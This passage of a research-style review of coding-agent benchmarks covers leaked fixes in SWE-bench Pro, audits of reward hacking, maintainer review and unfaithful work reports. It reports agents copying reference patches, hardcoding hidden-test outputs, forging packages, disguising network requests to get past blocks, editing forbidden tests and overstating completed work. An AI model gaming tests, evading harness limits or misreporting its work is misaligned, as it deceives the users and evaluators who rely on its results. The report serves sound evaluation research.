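# List every commit that touched this file, including later ones
git log --all --oneline -- src/locale.py

# Print what one of those commits changed, here the maintainers' fix
git show <commit>
```

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro run in which Claude Opus 4.7 did this. An agent with internet access can also download the fix from GitHub.

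*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) distinguishes this kind of leak, in which the model can find the fix by running ordinary commands, from training contamination, in which the fix was in the model's training data. Evaluators can stop lookups by deleting the later commits and blocking the network, but neither step stops a model from reproducing a fix it learned in training.

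### Cursor's audit

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured how often agents look up the answer (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, June 2026). An auditing agent read 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor saw the task and full transcript but not whether the run had passed, so the result couldn't influence its verdict. It concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix.

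In 57% of all runs, Opus found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the repository's history. A few cases were more blatant. One agent found a mirror site with the hidden tests and the reference patch, and another obtained hidden tests and hardcoded the error message they checked for.

Jain then ran the benchmark again in a stricter harness. It replaces the repository's history with a single commit until scoring, and blocks all network access except to package registries, from which agents install software. Jain also tested SWE-bench Multilingual, a related set of tasks in several programming languages:

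| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
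| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Drops of 14 and 21 points across 731 tasks on SWE-bench Pro are far too large to be chance. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on that benchmark too.

The leak also distorted comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points in the standard harness and by 6 in the strict one. More than half of the apparent progress therefore came from access to the answers. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last among the 18 model configurations Jain lists.

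### Why 63% of passes but only 14 points?

Opus passed 87.1% of the 731 tasks, or about 637, and the auditor marked about 401 of those passes as retrieved. Excluding them would lower the pass rate to 32%. When Opus could no longer look up the fix, it still passed 73% of the tasks, about 103 fewer than before. So only about a quarter of the marked passes seem to have depended on the lookup, and Opus could probably have worked out the other fixes it copied.

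*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for individual tasks. A frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). The other 114 may overstate how much the model depended on copying, since an agent that solves a task once can fail it on another attempt for unrelated reasons.

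The drop in score is stronger evidence than the auditor's label. The label depends on a model's reading of long transcripts, and Jain doesn't report how often people agreed with it. It also shows that the agent retrieved the fix, but not whether it needed to. The drop comes from running the same model on the same tasks with the same tests, so measuring it requires no interpretation. However, only the label shows how the agents got the answers and which routes to block.

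The drop reflects more than lost ability, though, because the strict harness also blocks documentation and older commits, which a developer might consult for good reasons. OpenAI's audit also found that many SWE-bench Pro tests require details missing from the task. A copied fix contains those details, but a valid fix that an agent worked out for itself may not, so some of the 103 lost passes could be valid fixes that the tests wrongly rejected.

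Dan and colleagues' results suggest that this effect is substantial. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, kept later history out of the containers and blocked all network access except to the model itself. With these changes, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. These models are newer than Opus 4.8, so the repairs can't fully explain the scores, but the results show that the best current agents don't need to look up the fixes. The agents could still have memorized some of the fixes, which are older than the models.

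Cursor has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a coding product, develops Composer 2.5, and recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But Jain reports that Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and says that Cursor doesn't consider the model's standard score reliable. Cursor would probably have left that out if it only wanted to embarrass its competitors.

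Anthropic advertised a score of 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, not 87.1%, according to the software vendor Vellum, which cites Anthropic's system card. That is close to Cursor's strict result. Anthropic may have restricted access to the answers too, but differences in harness or effort could also explain the gap.

### Other benchmarks and newer models

Similar leaks have raised scores elsewhere. In SWE-bench Multilingual, later commits were removed from the containers for Python projects but not from those for projects in other languages. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eight models on its 300 tasks before and after a full cleanup. No model's score rose, and Opus 4.7 fell by 8 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which includes tasks drawn from real game repositories, four of five agent configurations retrieved the original source when the network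 was open, and all four scored higher than they did without network access.

When Datacurve compared DeepSWE with SWE-bench Pro, it also checked for runs that passed by reading the answer, and gave them a separate verdict, "CHEATED". VentureBeat reports that Datacurve found Claude models doing this through the Git history in SWE-bench Pro's containers. Shi explains in *DeepSWE* (2026) that DeepSWE avoids this problem because its tasks are original and have no published solution to find.

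Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, which released SWE-bench Pro, conducted the largest audit, covering 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. One model judged each run, a second challenged the verdict, and a third decided when the two disagreed. They counted a run as a violation only if the transcript showed a concrete shortcut, a deliberate choice to take it, and a connection to the grade.

On SWE-bench Pro, they compared models from the same developer on tasks that all of them had passed, and counted a task if any passing attempt at it was a violation:

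| Model | Tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 of 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% |

The rise fits Jain's finding that newer models exploited the leak more. The sudden fall is harder to explain. Luo and colleagues used existing runs and did not ensure that every model had the same access to the network or to later commits, so the newest models may have had fewer opportunities for violations. Differences in which tasks the models passed explain only a little of the fall, because Fable 5 had violations on 24 of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

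Dan and colleagues offer some independent evidence that lookups have become less common. When they left the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Opus 5 (5%) contacted a code-hosting site, and 25 of those downloaded the task's own repository. But their tasks were also clearer by then, so the agent had less reason to search.

The judges' accuracy is also uncertain. Two members of Luo's team independently labeled each of 39 runs as a legitimate pass, a violation, or a pass that was unearned for another reason, and they agreed on 31. The judges matched all 31. But a perfect score on 31 runs is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, and the eight excluded runs were the ones people found hard to classify.

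### Repairs that leave another route open

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that tracks model performance, found agents using both commit history and the network on SWE-bench Pro. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS moved the original history to a hidden folder, gave agents a fresh repository with one commit, and blocked five GitHub addresses. CAIS warns that more capable models may find other ways around these measures. An agent that searched the whole disk might find the hidden folder, and blocking GitHub doesn't block copies on other sites, such as the mirror site in Cursor's audit.

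Luo and colleagues tried to fix one leak by removing the commit that an agent had read. The agent's original command failed when they replayed it, but when they let agents attempt the task again, one of seven found a readable copy of the withheld test elsewhere in the container. After they deleted the copy, none of the new attempts reached the protected material, and one passed legitimately. They recommend testing every repair with fresh attempts as well as a replay.

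Before Luo and colleagues cut off external access, the score on a robotics task mostly measured whether a model could find a file describing a robot. Three models had retrieved the same description from different repositories, so blocking a single address would not have been enough. With all external access cut off, only one of the three models passed, and only in one of its three attempts.

Dan and colleagues found that when the network was blocked, some agents forged the software packages they couldn't download or edited the container's store of downloaded packages. The tests passed in the agent's own container but failed when the evaluators applied the patch to a clean copy, because the forged files weren't part of the patch. Gemini also disguised a download request as traffic to its own model provider, the only address it could reach, but the harness blocked the request.

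### Is looking up the fix cheating?

Many of these agents had no instruction against looking up the fix. Human developers search for error messages, read a project's history and apply fixes that others have written. A user whose software has a known bug would usually prefer the maintainers' tested patch to a new one, and an agent that ignored it might do worse work.

The argument for calling it cheating is that a high score on SWE-bench Pro is supposed to predict how well an agent fixes bugs nobody has fixed yet, and copying an existing fix is weak evidence of that ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* calls it cheating for a model to read the human solution in later commits, and Epoch prevents this by removing those commits and network access. Hamin and Edelman's definition of cheating also covers lookups, even if the agent broke no instruction.

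The validity of the score and the agent's conduct are better judged separately. A copied fix makes the score misleading even if the agent had every reason to think it was allowed to search. Showing that the agent misbehaved takes further evidence, such as an ignored instruction or a final report that presents the copied patch as the agent's own diagnosis. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, often looked for the known fix after Phan and colleagues had told it not to, which is much better evidence of dishonesty than any of the lookups in Cursor's audit. The prompt can also encourage lookups without mentioning them. Jain found that agents tried more of these shortcuts when told to keep working without stopping.

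Evaluators also differ on which lookups to disallow. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists two kinds as shortcuts around local debugging: retrieving the solution itself, such as a patch, and searching outside sources for information specific to the fix. This leaves room for reading general documentation. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) uses a blunter rule that bans `git log` and `git show`. Where the harness can't disable them, it marks a passing run as failed if either command appears in the transcript. That rule is easy to apply, but it also fails an agent that used the commands only to find out why someone wrote a line of code years before the bug.

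Removing only the later commits, as Epoch does, is the better solution because an agent can still read the project's history without finding the answer. Jain makes a similar point about benchmarks in general. If an evaluation is meant to test how well agents use everything around a real codebase, the task can include open access, but whoever publishes the score should say so.

### Correct patches from disorderly work

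Even agents that write their own patches can reach them in very different ways. In *AgentLens: Revealing The Lucky Pass Problem in SWE-Agent Evaluation*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied passes that came from haphazard work. Their framework is separate from the AgentLens benchmark by Podivilov and colleagues. They used SWE-bench Verified runs by eight models in the OpenHands harness and scored the 1,136 passing runs on 47 tasks that had enough passes for comparison.

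A program first labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. It then merges other passing runs of the same task into a branching map of known routes to a solution. A run gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well it matches these routes and how coherently it moves from exploring to editing to testing. Passing runs with scores below 47 are "Lucky Passes", and 122 runs (10.7%) fell into this group:

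| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until something worked | 42 |
| Incomplete fix that the tests accepted | 41 |
| Short run with no verification | 19 |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

An unusual but valid approach isn't luck, and an incomplete fix that passes is a wrong pass that better tests could catch. Excluding runs with these labels leaves 66, or 5.8% of the passes, in which the only problem was how the agent worked.

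The cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary. Sahoo and colleagues took it from a pilot study, where it best separated passing from failing runs under a different formula, then applied it to this score. They also ran an agreement study in which five engineers and two models labeled 200 steps. It supports the labels for individual steps (kappa 0.93) but doesn't show that engineers would call these 122 runs lucky. Because the map comes from runs that passed, an agent that works in an unusual way may score badly for that reason alone.

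The share of Lucky Passes varied widely between models. They made up 0.5% of passes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18.7% for Opus 4.6, which often submitted short, unverified fixes. The highest rate was 23.2%, for GPT-4.1. Ranking the models by average score instead of pass rate would be a poor way for a developer to choose an agent, because it moved GPT-4o from eighth to third even though GPT-4o solved only 35% of the tasks.

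Passes reached through disorderly work are a much smaller problem for a benchmark than copied fixes. An agent that submits a correct patch after ten clumsy attempts has still solved the task, even if it wasted time and money. Disorderly work matters more when developers train new models on successful transcripts, since the new models may learn the bad habits. Repeating the task and measuring pass^k directly tests whether an agent got lucky and would fail next time.

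### Correct databases, broken procedures

In customer service, the way an agent reaches the result can matter as much as the result. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for corrupt successes on τ-bench, where agents must follow a company's written policy. They ran three models four times on each retail and airline task. A success survived their stricter grading only if the agent met all six of these conditions:

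- It followed the policy.
- It described the policy correctly.
- It reported data from the tools accurately.
- It claimed only actions that it had taken.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions or explained why it couldn't.

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one condition:

| Agent | Domain | Original success rate | Success with all six conditions | Share of successes that were corrupt |
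|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral led Kimi by 7 points on the original measure but trailed it by 11 on the stricter one. Consistency fell even more. GPT-5 passed 58% of retail tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% when every attempt had to meet all six conditions.

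GPT-5 judged the conditions, with access to the policy, the expected result and the full transcript. Cao and colleagues checked its judgments in three ways. For harmful or unnecessary actions, a program compared the agent's actions with the task's expected actions and confirmed an extra action in 215 of 238 cases (90%). For other kinds of error, people confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen findings (89%). The researchers also read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with about 95% of those labels. Removing the mistakes would lower the airline shares by only about two to four percentage points.

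All three checks start from errors that the judge reported, so they can't show how many it missed, and the true shares could be higher. This matters most for GPT-5, which judged its own runs and had the best result. The manual reading suggests that the judge rarely reported violations wrongly in the other models' runs, but it can't rule out that the judge missed more of GPT-5's violations.

The wide definition of corrupt success matters more than the judge's errors. Four of the six conditions concern what the agent told the customer or how it handled the customer's questions and wishes, and another compares its claims with its actions. Only the first directly tests whether the agent broke the company's rules. For the airline runs, the published breakdown implies 13 rule violations by GPT-5, 14 by Kimi and 23 by Mistral. Even if each violation occurred in a different successful run, only about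 11%, 15% and 29% of their successes would be corrupt in the narrower sense of breaking a required rule.

Many of the other errors could still hurt a customer. Mistral miscalculated refunds and invented flight details. GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had confirmed it, then never carried it out. A customer who relies on that promise has good reason to complain, even if the database matches the target.

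A flaw in the benchmark contributed to some corrupt successes. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and signaled the end of the conversation in the same message. The conversation then stopped before the agent could act, and the run passed by accident if the expected database was the unchanged one.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their all-or-nothing rule treats a small misstatement as seriously as an unauthorized payment, and they suggest weighting violations by risk. The rule also needs a written policy to check against, which many coding requests lack. It does not cover violations of unwritten norms, such as a team's habits about what an agent may touch.

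## Human review of code that passed

Most software projects have standards that no test enforces, such as where a helper function belongs and how much documentation it needs. On open-source projects, maintainers apply these standards when they review a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. A patch is mergeable if a maintainer would accept it as it stands. Several evaluators have checked whether patches that pass tests are also mergeable.

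### A first comparison on 18 issues

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared hidden tests with human review on 18 issues from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on them without seeing the tests and passed 38% of the time. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, each for a different issue, and found that none was mergeable.

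The 38% and the zero aren't directly comparable, because only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. If a third of all passing patches were mergeable, four in a row would still fail review about one time in five. The defects that the reviewers found are more informative:

| Defect | Patches that passed the tests | Patches that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
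| Too few new tests | 4 of 4 | 10 of 11 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 3 of 4 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 3 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Other problems with code quality | 2 of 4 | 7 of 11 |

With one exception, the tests separated working patches from broken ones, but they gave almost no information about the other four kinds of defect. One passing patch added a function for slicing text by visible characters, so that an emoji built from several codes counts as one character. The function gave the right results, but the patch checked inputs unnecessarily, didn't use an existing helper function, and lacked adequate tests and documentation.

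The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch mergeable, and an average of 42 minutes per patch across all 15. A patch that fails review can still save work, since 26 minutes is about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole task. METR describes these estimates as very rough, and they didn't come from the original developers.

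Some of the defects may also be due to the prompt, which told the agent to run the projects' formatting checks but didn't mention documentation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations behind current models, and later work found that maintainers accept some passing patches.

### Maintainers review SWE-bench patches

METR (2026) made a larger comparison, this time with reviewers who maintain the projects. Two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest reviewed 296 AI patches for SWE-bench Verified issues. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They were not told which patches were human.

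They accepted only 68% of the human patches. The researchers treated this as the highest rate that anyone could expect from these reviewers and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. They counted patches that failed the tests as rejections. After the adjustment, acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. The unadjusted gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply how often the maintainers accepted a passing patch:

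```
P = average share of issues where the patch passed the tests
M = average share of issues where a maintainer accepted it

unadjusted gap:  P − M        = 34.9 points
adjusted gap:    P − M / 0.68 = 24.2 points

so M ≈ 23%, P ≈ 58% and M / P ≈ 39%
```

The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches, which had all passed the same tests.

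The standard error understates the uncertainty in the adjusted gap, because the calculation treats 68% as exact. That figure comes from 47 human patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points.

Reviewers gave one main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the issue. The last two are functional errors that the tests had missed. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

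METR also converted both measures into a time horizon, the length of task in human working time at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. Both numbers are imprecise because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but a forecaster who used the test-based number would greatly overestimate what maintainers would accept on a first attempt.

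It is unclear whether the gap has since narrowed. In this sample, acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, but the difference mostly disappears if only the leading model at each point is counted. The newest model in the sample was also more than a year old by late 2026.

### How much a rejection means

The maintainers rejected a third of the human patches that the projects had already merged, so their reviews were noisy. The noise doesn't explain the gap between human and agent patches, since the same maintainers reviewed both under the same conditions. But they may have recognized some of the human patches, which would have made the comparison unfair to the agents.

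The study also doesn't show how often two maintainers would agree, because the two scikit-learn maintainers split their patches between them. The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the large gap there could reflect either the project's strictness or the reviewer's.

Merge decisions also depend on taste, so the researchers tried a looser standard to reduce its influence. A patch passed if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. Calculated as before, the adjusted gap shrinks from 24 points to about 18. Pickiness about final details seems to explain some of the gap, but most of it remains.

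The agents also got only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. This is a good reason not to treat the acceptance rate as a limit on what agents can do, and METR explicitly doesn't. Some rejected patches might have needed only a quick fix, such as adding missing documentation, but neither study measured second attempts, so nobody knows how many would have been accepted after one review comment. The first attempt is still the relevant one for a developer who wants to leave an agent unattended.

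The maintainers had instructions to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. Missing tests were the only defect that all four passing patches shared in the 2025 study.

### Maintainers' standards as graded criteria

Human reviews are hard to reuse, because a new model submits new patches that somebody has to read. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards in advance instead. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Programs and model judges then apply the maintainers' criteria:

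| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The change works | Hidden tests, which a model can adapt to the names the agent chose |
| The project still builds and follows its style rules | Commands that must finish without an error |
| The agent's new tests are useful | The new tests must fail on the original code |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a model judge |
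| The code follows the project's conventions | A model judge with a written rule |

The third check counts an agent's new test only if the test fails on the old code. Suppose an agent repairs the leap-year function from the first section, which wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year, and adds a test for 2024. The broken function also passes that test, so the test couldn't have caught the bug. A test for 1900 would count because the broken function fails it.

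Some criteria are "blockers", meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, so minor style faults lower the score by only a few points.

Deciding what should be a blocker takes judgment. In one task, the agent had to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for only the first line of longer warnings, roughly like this:

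```cpp
// What the maintainer required
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may stop working.\n";

// The pattern in Opus 4.8's patch
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr     << "Other tools may stop working.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the output gives the same result for both. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version will split each long warning between the file and the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker. Another reviewer might have merged the patch and left a comment, but the objection is about a likely future bug, not just taste.

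Each task's author tests the criteria by trying to get a bad solution accepted and a valid but unusual one rejected. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer wrong passes than on SWE-bench Pro, though elsewhere they use the same figure for all grading errors. Outsiders can't easily check the figure because the tasks are private. Human judgment enters only when the maintainers write the criteria. No maintainer reads the agent's patch, so the usual mistakes of model judges can still affect the score.

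Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and larger tasks. It puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning requirements that a careful developer would infer from the request and the code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one function and a sibling function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. These were the scores at launch for six of the eight models in Cognition's comparison:

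| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

A patch can clear every blocker and still lose points for style, so the share of patches that would be mergeable by the benchmark's own standard is at least as high as these scores.

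Cognition also competes on its own benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's score of 50.0% on the previous version. That score was third among the eight models in the later comparison. SWE-2 came sixth on the new version, so Cognition doesn't seem to have designed the update to favor its own model.

The standard may be higher than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its audits often found edge cases that the merged code had missed. So some of the original human patches would probably fail too. Without a score for human developers, it is hard to know how 45% compares with what a good contributor would score.

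### Most of the tests, few of the assignments

A patch can also satisfy most of its requirements and still not be ready to merge. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) measured this with tests alone, on 101 assignments from real repositories. Each assignment puts the agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, played by a language model, who know different parts of the requirements. The agent starts with a short handoff, questions its colleagues, writes the code and reports what it has finished. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines on average (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*).

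An assignment counts as completed only if all its tests pass. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% of the fail-to-pass tests, which check the new behavior, and completed 7 assignments. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% and completed 8. None of the other nine models completed more than one.

All-or-nothing grades like this one are harsh on large jobs, and a maintainer might well merge a patch with a small fault and fix it later. But these agents failed more than a third of the tests, so most of the incomplete assignments probably weren't close to passing.

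Missing information explained only some of the failures. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the full requirements at the start, it passed almost 79% of the tests but completed only 8 assignments. In Opus 5.5's runs, 56% of the failed tests that could be traced to a requirement involved one the agent already had.

The agents' reports would have misled a reviewer who relied on them. Of 826 requirements that Opus 5.5 reported as completed, 255 (31%) failed their tests. In 15 of the 94 assignments that forbade changes to existing tests, the agent changed or deleted test code. A reviewer could see those edits in the patch, but would find the 255 unmet requirements much more easily by running the tests than by reading thousands of lines.

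### What review adds and what it costs

Human review is most useful for properties that tests rarely cover, such as whether the next developer will understand the code, whether it duplicates something the project already has, and whether the new tests would catch a bug. Reviewers also find some functional errors in patches that passed the tests, though tests are better for checking many specific behaviors.

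Review mainly requires time from skilled people, either to read every patch or to write criteria in advance. If people read every patch, they must repeat the work for each new model, and the results soon go out of date. If maintainers write criteria in advance, evaluators can reuse them, but the initial work takes a long time. FrontierCode required more than 40 hours of work on each task, so the original 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

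Running the tests first leaves fewer patches to review. In the 2026 maintainer study, the five models made about 470 attempts, and only 265 passed and needed review. But reviewers never see correct patches that the tests wrongly reject. To estimate how many there were, METR had maintainers read 31 failed patches for 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those issues, though METR hadn't chosen the patches at random.

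## Real coding sessions, incidents and developers' own reports

Everyday coding sessions usually have no hidden tests, and often nobody reviews the code. A developer makes a request, reads the agent's final report, and finds out whether the report was true by using the software, if at all. Three 2026 studies of such sessions all draw at least partly on SWE-chat, a public dataset of sessions from developers who opted in to logging, so their results aren't fully independent.

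### A real edit and a fix that didn't work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues describe a user whose server kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables, and said this ensured they would exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Only after the user objected did the agent re-examine the routine and find that it discarded all the SQL it was supposed to run, because each piece began with a comment. In simplified form:

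```python
for chunk in schema_chunks:
    if chunk.startswith("--"):    # "--" begins a comment in SQL
        continue                  # true of every chunk
    db.execute(chunk)             # so this line never ran
```

The edit was real, so comparing the report with the list of changed files would not have revealed the problem, but listing the database's tables after the restart would have exposed it immediately.

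To find such cases, Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 episodes that an earlier study had labeled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They also compared each claim with the session's records instead of relying on the admission. For 56 of the 395 claims, the records could not settle what had gone wrong. They sorted the other 339 into four categories:

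| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence that could have had other causes |
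| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent called a new release healthy, but the health check was for an older version |

Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

Many of these claims came with real evidence for a different claim. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository had run 225 tests, all of which passed. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program, then told the user that the plugin should start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt. A program that searched the transcripts for a passing test would have accepted both reports.

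The 69.3% figure covers false claims that a user noticed and the agent admitted. Users probably notice overstated success most easily, because the feature doesn't work. A false claim to have read every file, which OverclaimBench was built to detect, leaves no such sign. Overstated success therefore probably makes up a smaller share of all false claims, including those nobody noticed.

Resolving a case took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were 3 turns and 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the averages. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and thinking between messages, but they include work that would have been needed even after an honest report, such as pushing the code to the right repository.

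Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. The false reports may explain only part of that difference, because broken software annoys people even when the agent is honest about it.

### How many reports contain a false claim?

For a less selective sample, Yang and colleagues drew 500 random SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each where they could, which left 435 usable reports. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool results that preceded it, and another verified the labels. They labeled a claim unfaithful only if those records contradicted it or it clearly went beyond what they showed. A missing test alone was not enough. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points).

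A miscounted to-do list counts as much toward the 37% as a fix that doesn't work, and a long report has more chances to contain an error, so the figure is not the share of tasks that failed.

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check reports. It identifies the checkable claims in a report, compares each one with the transcript up to that point, and gives a verdict with the supporting evidence. The four categories above guide what it looks for. The baseline was the same model with the same material and a single question, whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The published percentages imply these counts for the 2,356 claims in the comparison:

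| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |
| F1 on unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 on faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1, the average of the two | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The macro-F1 scores differ by about 13 points (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 15.5). The first row matters more to a user, since it shows that the baseline missed 195 false claims and FaithDetector missed 63.

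False claims also cluster. Of the 162 affected reports, 62 contained one false claim and 43 contained two, for a total of 148, so the 57 reports with three or more contained at least 336 of the 484.

FaithDetector's mistakes can be reasonable. In one case, it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, because nobody listed the folder afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the file had been absent before and the command normally creates it.

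These results look far better than Advani's, whose transcript judges were barely better than guessing. FaithDetector uses a much newer model and checks one claim at a time, which probably helps. But the two studies also define the right answer differently. Advani compared the judges' verdicts with a database, while FaithDetector and the annotators read the same records. If a transcript doesn't show that a feature is broken, both will miss it, and the detector's score won't fall. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. The 93% therefore shows that a model can largely reproduce a careful person's reading of a transcript, but not how many false claims running the software would reveal.

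### What developers complain about

Yang and colleagues started from episodes in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, in which Tang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Tang, Chen and colleagues looked for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible because the developer corrects the agent or objects. GPT-5.4 extracted possible episodes, and a second pass removed almost half of them because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Human experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

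Agents misreported the status of their own work in 22.58% of these episodes. Only violations of explicit instructions (38.33%) and misread intentions (26.95%) were more common. In more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also violated an instruction, and it reported the developer's condition as satisfied.

Tang and colleagues found that misalignment episodes became less frequent over time, but a growing share of them involved inaccurate self-reporting. They suggest that training may reward correct code more effectively than honest reports, but the trend is weak evidence for this. The rise was not statistically significant in either code editors or command-line tools when they analyzed the two separately. Self-reporting problems made up 26.7% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20.4% in editors, and the command-line sessions came mostly from later months, so the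 changing mix of tools could account for much of the rise. False reports may also have become less frequent overall, even as their share of episodes grew.

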